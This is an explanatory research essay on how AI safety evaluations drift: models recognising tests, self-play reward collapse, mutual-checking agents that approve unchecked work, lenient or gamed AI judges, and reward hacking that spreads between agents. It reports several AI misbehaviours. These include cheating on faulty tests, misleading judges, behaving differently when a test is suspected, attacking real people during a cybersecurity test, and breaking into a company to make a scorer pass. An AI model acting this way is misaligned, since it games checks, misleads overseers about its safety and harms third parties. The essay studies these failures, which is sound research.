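Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they collect the data, so they can't choose a more flattering one later. AI developers could do the same with safety thresholds. Before testing a model, a developer would publish the tasks or questions, the pass mark, who will judge the result, and how they will handle unclear answers.

Some of METR's recommended improvements to Anthropic's staff survey would be easy to register in advance, including more respondents, neutral wording and an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as less than a 1% chance. Anthropic would also have had to decide beforehand whether to follow up only with employees who gave worrying answers.

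Developers would still need to correct bad thresholds, but a change could apply only to models they had not yet begun to test. Under such a rule, the insider exclusions that Anthropic introduced eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 would have had to wait for a later model. Registration would not prevent weak elicitation or remove the incentive that Anthropic described, because a company would still have reason to argue that its model was just below a threshold that was expensive to cross.

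Anthropic's early policies were a form of registration, since they set out the safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. The company rewrote the policies as the first of those levels came near. A registered threshold would be harder to change if the developer needed someone else's consent. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability level, and the same requirement could apply to any change in that level.

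## Measurements of models that recognise a test

Leading AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use, but it is much less clear how far this changes their behaviour. The ability matters because a safety test is useful only if a model acts in the test as it would with real users. Suppose a model acts safely in 95% of test episodes, where it usually suspects a test, and in 80% of similar episodes with real users. Its score would overstate its safety with real users even though nobody had changed the test, as in one-sided gaming. This would be joint drift only if evaluators also adjusted in ways that made the test easier to pass, and benefited when models passed.

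Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking the model, reading its written reasoning or examining its internal activity. The three methods often give different results.

### Asking the model

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The set had 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and both groups included chats and longer coding sessions. The researchers generated new test transcripts with each model they studied. They took the real ones from public collections, which contained transcripts from many different models.

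This difference in authorship affected the results. When six models judged real coding sessions, all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The author's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores of real transcripts for the author's model family and the type of conversation, but gave the adjusted scores a weight of only 10% because some of the groups were small.

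Li and colleagues asked each model up to five questions about a transcript and used its share of "test" answers as its estimated probability that the transcript came from a test. They calculated AUROC, which measures how often a model gives a random test transcript a higher probability than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. Before the adjustment, the 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

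Even an AUROC of 0.89 is far from perfect. If the scores for tests and for real conversations followed normal curves of equal width, a model with that AUROC could identify about 54% of tests while mislabelling 5% of real conversations as tests. If one conversation in 100 were a test, only about a tenth of the conversations it labelled as tests would actually be tests.

On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview together gave an average probability of more than 0.83 that they were looking at a test. This is less striking given that the six models in the authorship experiment gave real coding sessions an average of about 0.5. Mentioning tests in the question may raise the probability a model gives. This doesn't affect AUROC if all scores rise equally, but they may not.

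A model that recognises a test when asked about it might not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Reading its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can use an AI judge to search that reasoning for mentions of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examines leading models before their release. In one test described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in one, or how often it acted on the possibility.

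This method gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) recounts UK AISI's earlier tests of two Claude models. When UK AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 brought up the subject unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

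Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing could presumably also recognise a test without writing about it.

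### Reading its activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for awareness that never appears in its reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with publicly available weights in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between paired prompts in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to get a "direction" for evaluation awareness. They then scored new prompts by how far the activations lay along that direction.

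At the best layer of each model, these internal scores separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. However, they correlated only weakly with the awareness the models stated in writing (below 0.19 for every model).

Part of the reason is that the models rarely mentioned a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers received the lowest score for stated awareness. Even if the internal scores had perfectly identified the other answers, the correlation would have been only about 0.4 for the model that mentioned tests most and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. But for four of the six models, the direction Heidari and colleagues found did no better than a random one.

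To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with ten probes like Heidari's and two other kinds of method, but none worked reliably. They had built the methods on the model before this training, and the training may have changed how the model represents tests internally.

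The section sign was also an imperfect label. In one version of the experiment, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. It also appeared in 14.8% of real conversations. The model seems to have recognised exam questions much better than safety tests.

Outside evaluators usually can't read the activations of commercial models, but developers can. In Anthropic's audits, an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

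### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. According to Kaplan (2026) in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models avoid hazards when they advise or control a robot. In one task, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two models with publicly available weights also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

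The difference may have little to do with suspicion. In four of the six versions of each task, the model only had to describe or plan what the robot should do. In the other two, it controlled the robot step by step, and DeepSeek's model was much less safe. Across all the models with visible reasoning, suspicion was also more common in the describing and planning versions (19% of episodes) than in the step-by-step versions (6%).

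Suppose DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 20% of episodes in the first four versions and 70% in the other two, whether or not it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in each version as often as the models did overall, it would act unsafely in 27% of episodes with suspicion and 38% of those without. These are close to the real figures, even though suspicion has no effect in the example. Comparing episodes with and without suspicion within each version would be more convincing.

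Models that suspect a test don't always become more cautious, either. In one episode, DeepSeek's model was instructed to pour bleach into acid and recognised that it was in a simulated test. It reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the bleach, and it did.

Experiments can separate the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested from the effect of the circumstances that produce the suspicion. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added statements about a test to the reasoning of several models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Donnelly and colleagues, who summarise that study, also cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which similar changes did affect how often models took covert actions. The effect may depend on the model and the behaviour. A model may also still recognise a test after statements about it are removed, so Knecht's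 result may underestimate the effect of recognition.

A model can behave worse when it believes nothing is real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain what it did.

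Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could have produced a real improvement, but the models could also have been more aware of the evaluation, in which case the better behaviour might disappear outside the test.

### What models learn about tests in training

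Benchmark designers publish example tasks, scoring rules and results so that others can check their work. AI developers collect training text from the web, so this material can end up in the training data of later models, along with discussions of how earlier models behaved. A model that has learned what a type of test looks like may recognise a new example that was never online. This differs from memorising the answers to specific tasks, which OpenAI found models had done with SWE-bench Verified.

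Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely when tested, even when their reasoning never mentions a test. Donnelly and colleagues, who cite this result, trained their model on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that adds the section sign during tests, and their model began to add it during tests too. Descriptions of how models behave in tests can therefore influence how a model behaves in them. Real descriptions probably have a weaker effect, because they make up a tiny part of a model's training data, while the invented documents all repeated a few facts.

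Training can also make a model behave better in tests than in real use, even when the model doesn't recognise the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Kaplan recounts that further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks, which served as an independent check.

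### An evaluator that would not certify

Evaluators have responded, mostly by making tests harder to recognise. Models often suspected that early versions of SayDo were tests, so Alt placed one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the original author's influence remains, even when a model rewrites the last nine messages instead of one.

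Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. Statements that it was in a test appeared so often in the model's output that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. In the earnings game, the equivalent would be an analyst who stops publishing forecasts for the pump maker instead of lowering them to 98 cents. The evaluator withheld its assessment even though outside evaluators generally depend on developers for access, which gave it some reason to be accommodating.

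This is a single case, and the evaluator's refusal does not mean the model failed. A developer can still release a model based on its own tests. The evaluator also relied on statements in the model's output, which can be misleading. If a later model recognised tests just as well but mentioned them less, as Opus 4.6 did compared with Opus 4.5, an evaluator using the same criterion might certify it for the wrong reason.

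Evaluators could make tests easier to pass by excusing bad behaviour whenever a model thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even then.

The evidence so far fits one-sided adaptation better than joint drift. Training sometimes makes models behave better in tests than elsewhere, but outside evaluators have responded with more realistic tests and, in one case, by withholding a verdict. Joint drift is more plausible inside the companies, where the developer sets the test and benefits when its model passes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A developer would make its own target easier, even with the same questions, if its models increasingly recognised the tests and it kept counting passes without allowing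 for the effect on their behaviour.

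## Controlled experiments with models that set, solve and judge tasks

Two AI agents that repeatedly check each other's work can end up approving it without checking it. Experiments on this come closer to showing joint drift than evidence from public benchmarks or safety testing. Most other experiments with AI judges show one-sided gaming, because the judge stays the same while the model learns what the judge accepts. In such experiments, researchers choose the rewards and usually know the right answers, so they can measure motives and real quality directly.

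### A model that writes its own tasks

In self-play, one or more models write tasks and solve them. This saves developers from collecting tasks from people, but it also gives a model some influence over its own tests. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to write short Python programs and predict what they print. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward.

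As the solver, the model predicts each program's output 16 times. The truth reward for a prediction is 1 if it matches the program's actual output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward is the fraction of the 16 predictions that give the same output as that prediction, whether or not it is correct.

When the model writes a program, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate on eight further attempts, so the reward is higher the more often the solver fails. In one version, the solver succeeds by predicting the program's real output. In the other, it succeeds by matching the output that the writer claimed. The second version can reward the writer for its own mistakes, since a correct prediction won't match a wrong claim.

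An optional filter lets a program into training only if it runs and prints the same output twice. Pu and colleagues tested seven of the eight possible combinations, in Python and in a simple arithmetic language where every valid expression has exactly one answer.

| Filter | Writer's reward uses | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
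| On | Real output | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Truth | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, the Python model also got better at writing code and at working out a program's input from its output. That suggests real improvement, since training had rewarded neither skill.

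### How agreement replaces correctness

Suppose a program prints 12, and in 16 attempts the solver predicts 12 six times and 10 the other ten times. Under the agreement reward, each correct prediction earns 6/16, or about 0.38, and each wrong one earns 10/16, or about 0.63. Training makes 10 more common until all 16 predictions are 10. Every prediction then earns the full reward, so training stops changing the predictions. In the unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the average reward exceeded true accuracy by almost 1, the maximum possible, within about 200 training steps.

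With the filter on, the agreement reward worked well, even though it never uses the right answer. A likely reason is that correct predictions all match when a program has a definite output, while wrong ones usually differ from each other. If five of the 16 predictions are right and the other eleven are all different, each right prediction earns 5/16 and each wrong one earns 1/16. Correct predictions have no such advantage when the program has no definite output.

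Without the filter, the truth reward failed in Python for another reason. The training set filled up with programs whose output can change from run to run, so no prediction of it is reliably right. The simple language has no such programs, and the truth reward kept accuracy there close to its starting level.

In the unfiltered Python runs with the agreement reward, accuracy surprisingly collapsed sooner when the writer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues explain that a better-informed writer produces cleaner programs, on which the solver can settle on a shared answer faster, even if that answer is wrong. With the filter on, accuracy reached 67% under the same two rewards, so good task-writing isn't harmful in itself. The evidence that better task-writing generally makes a collapse worse is also thin, since in the simple language the run with the better-informed writer ended at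 38% and the other at 18%.

When a filter lets through faulty programs, a collapse can begin before test scores reveal it. When the researchers let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions barely changed. When they let through 40%, accuracy in predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. A combined score that included other kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level, so an evaluator who watched only that score would have seen no problem.

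The writer earns more when the solver fails, unlike an analyst who wants the company to meet the forecast. The easy target here is the consensus among the solver's own answers, not an easy task. That consensus moves toward whatever the solver is about to predict, which is the second sign of joint drift. The real output provides an independent check that exposes the failure. But the solver is in effect marking its own work, so no separate evaluator gains when it passes.

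Rewarding a writer for difficulty can also work as intended. As the solver improves, the writer gets less reward for familiar tasks, so it has to find harder ones. In R-Zero, a self-play system that Huang and colleagues described in 2025, the questions did become harder from one round to the next. In the filtered Python runs, useful tasks became scarce instead. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the writer's programs entered the training set, and learning stalled.

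### Two agents that check each other

When two parties check each other's work, each can gain from the other's approval. Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a game to study this, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also used it. In each of ten rounds, two agents each do a task, such as looking for a bug in some code, and then accept or reject each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading the complete log of the other's work. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and an agent can send only about 1,000, so the only verdict the rules allow is to reject.

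After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and both earn 10 points for each correct verdict. They remember all earlier rounds and write private notes for later ones. According to Luo and colleagues, Shi and colleagues tested ten models and found that agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

The reason is that accepting the other agent's work before its log arrives often earns more points than rejecting it. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting scores higher whenever p exceeds 1/2. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the work was correct about 87% of the time, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule required, earned 1.3.

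A penalty for accepting faulty work could reverse this, but it would have to be large. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. The average rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p.

They are equal when

λ = (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty must therefore exceed 1 if p is 0.6, about 11 if p is 0.87, and 196 if p is 0.99. It has to grow as the agents' work improves, because a reviewer who checks nothing is then rarely wrong. Paying reviewers for accuracy thus lets them profit without checking, whereas paying analysts for accuracy in the shading model made easy forecasts less attractive.

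Luo and colleagues ran the game on ten sequences of tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, a model with publicly available weights. No agent accepted work without the log in the first round, but every agent had done so by the sixth. When agents were told that a rejection had been wrong, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time. After such a note, they accepted work without the log in the next round 72% of the time. In the last four rounds, both agents accepted 97.5% of the time, although about 13% of the work was wrong.

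### Rewarding evidence

Luo and colleagues then trained the model with rewards that depend on whether an agent has received the full log. With the log, an agent earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without it, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work is correct, so accepting is the worse choice for every value of p. The researchers also rewarded agents for doing their own tasks correctly, because an earlier version of the training without this reward had made their work worse.

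The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The share of tasks done correctly hardly changed, from 87.0% before training to 86.5% after. Agents still received feedback that most of their rejections were wrong, but they seldom relaxed the rule.

Rejecting everything is of little use when most of the work is good, so it matters how the trained agents behave when the log can arrive. Once they had the complete log, they accepted the work in 92.3% of cases, about as often as before training. But 33.0% of their verdicts accepted work without a complete log, down from 47.5% before training. In some of these cases, the log had arrived nearly complete or in a slightly different format, which the researchers' strict check did not count as complete.

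### After the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a shorter version of the game to find out what keeps mutual approval going. The study used 15 pairs of agents from each of three models. In every pair, the agents had already accepted each other's work twice without the log. The study then continued the game from each pair's saved memory with one thing changed. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

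| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The game announces that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10-point penalty should have been enough to deter agents from accepting. For any p below 1, accepting earns 10p − 10 on average, which is less than the 10(1 − p) from rejecting. The agents mostly kept accepting, but they had only four rounds to adjust and the game didn't explain the penalty.

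Replacing one agent did not reliably end the habit either. While rewards continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent reached mutual acceptance within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of new agents. Cahyono's best remedy was to remove the message limit, which made the rule possible to follow. The experienced agents then read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

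Mutual checking shows all five signs of joint drift to some degree. Each agent lowers its standard of evidence toward what the other can provide, and both receive more reward as a result. Pairs that never received a reward never drifted, which is the simplest form of the fourth sign. The true quality of the work, measured independently, was lower than the acceptance rate in the late rounds suggested.

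The main reservation is that the original standard was impossible to meet. Cahyono acknowledges that accepting a good summary may be a sensible response to such a rule, but accepting one is harder to defend once it is no longer rewarded.

### Judges that stay the same

An AI judge can be lenient without any drift. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 27 AI judges with human verdicts on 1,019 recordings of agents using computers. The judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. Failures made up 57% of the recordings, so if the judges had been equally likely to err on failures and successes, the ratio would have been only about 1.3 to one.

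The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, about three times as many as when they changed the screenshots. The judges could therefore easily miss a failure if the agent ended with a confident claim of success. Nothing in the experiment rewarded leniency, so leniency alone doesn't show that a judge and a model have adjusted to each other.

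AI judges may also become more lenient when they are told what depends on their verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three AI judges the same 1,520 answers and asked whether each was safe. Some versions of the instructions added that low scores would get the model being judged retrained or permanently shut down, and another said that high scores would get it released to millions of users. The largest change on borderline answers to safety questions came with the release version, which lowered the share that one judge marked as unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%.

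The typical effect was much smaller. The detailed results include 72 comparisons on two sets of safety questions, HarmBench and WildGuard. The share of answers marked unsafe fell in 46 of them, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The average fall was 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

It is also unclear why the judges became more lenient. A judge that took the consequences seriously should have been stricter before a release to millions of people. The leniency may be a general reaction to any mention of high stakes. Gupta and colleagues searched one judge's written reasoning in 4,560 verdicts and found no references to the stakes. Some models similarly recognise a test without mentioning it. The judges had nothing to gain from a pass, so the third sign of joint drift is missing.

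### Models that learn what a judge accepts

An unchanged judge can become easier to satisfy if a model trains against it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems. Their reward was a judge's estimate that an answer was correct, made without access to the answer key. Wang used the key to measure true accuracy independently. The table shows four of the 12 pairings, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

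| Judge | Model in training | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Wang recorded the judge's acceptance rate in 11 of the 12 pairings, and it rose in all 11. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level in any pairing. Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers.

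To test whether the training was too short to teach the models any mathematics, Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward was the problem for that model. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under most judges may have had another cause.

Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers often use a stronger AI judge as a check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used marks from a large OpenAI model to train smaller judges. They then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges, and the large model marked the results. When the smaller judges gave a mark without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the top mark of 9 from them, but the large model's marks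 ended up falling, which exposed one-sided gaming by the trained models.

When the smaller judges reasoned before giving a mark, the large judge's marks rose too. But the researchers read 100 answers from one of the models being marked and found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering well. The same model beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, where the judge was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

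The smaller judges had learned to reason by imitating the large one, so they probably shared its weaknesses, in which case the large judge was not an independent check. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without this imitation, models trained to score well with them no longer scored well with the large judge. Consulting several judges may not help much either. Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tend to make the same mistakes, and that a vote among the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone.

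### Cheating that spreads

Agents also learn from what an evaluator has accepted from others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and forbade them to get around the tests, but an automatic check accepted any code that passed.

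Agents based on GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether the check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference may come from the problems, since those on which one agent had already cheated may be easier to cheat on.

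Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the earlier work. Planting a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably high because agents knew how acceptance worked. In a separate test where agents saw no earlier work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted that sentence.

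Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still cheated, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and the cheat itself shows them a method. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the check had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% if it had been accepted.

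In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds but did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

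This is one-sided gaming that spreads from agent to agent, because the automatic check never changed and had no incentives. It would become joint drift if the people running the agents noticed the faulty test and kept it because the passes made their results look good.

### From small games to real use

Faulty tests are the most realistic part of these experiments, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Agents have also tried to defeat a check outside such games. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Luo and colleagues report METR's finding that the agents were trying to make the test's scorer pass impossible tasks. Only the agents were trying to do this, so it was not joint drift either, but it suggests that impossible tasks can lead to serious misbehaviour in real systems.

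The mutual-checking game is less typical, because reviewers can usually read the work they review. Agents in the game also remember every round in full, and Cahyono's results suggest that this memory sustains the habit. An agent that starts each review with no memory of earlier ones would have less chance to develop the habit.

The rates depend heavily on the model and the game. Shi and colleagues tested ten models. On the task sequences that Luo and colleagues compared, both agents accepted without the log in 14% of rounds with Gemma 4 31B and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

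The models trained in the self-play and judge experiments were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger judges are generally harder to fool, but larger models may also be better at finding a judge's weaknesses. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to mislead a judge with about 120 billion.

The reviewers in the mutual-checking game earned points for accurate verdicts, so approving work earned points only because most of it was good. An experiment closer to the earnings game would reward a reviewer directly for each pass, with a small penalty for errors, and let both sides keep learning. Researchers could vary the reward for a pass while keeping the quality of the work fixed and hidden from both agents. If approvals rose with the reward, that would be direct evidence that an AI evaluator lowers its standard when it gains more from passing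 work.
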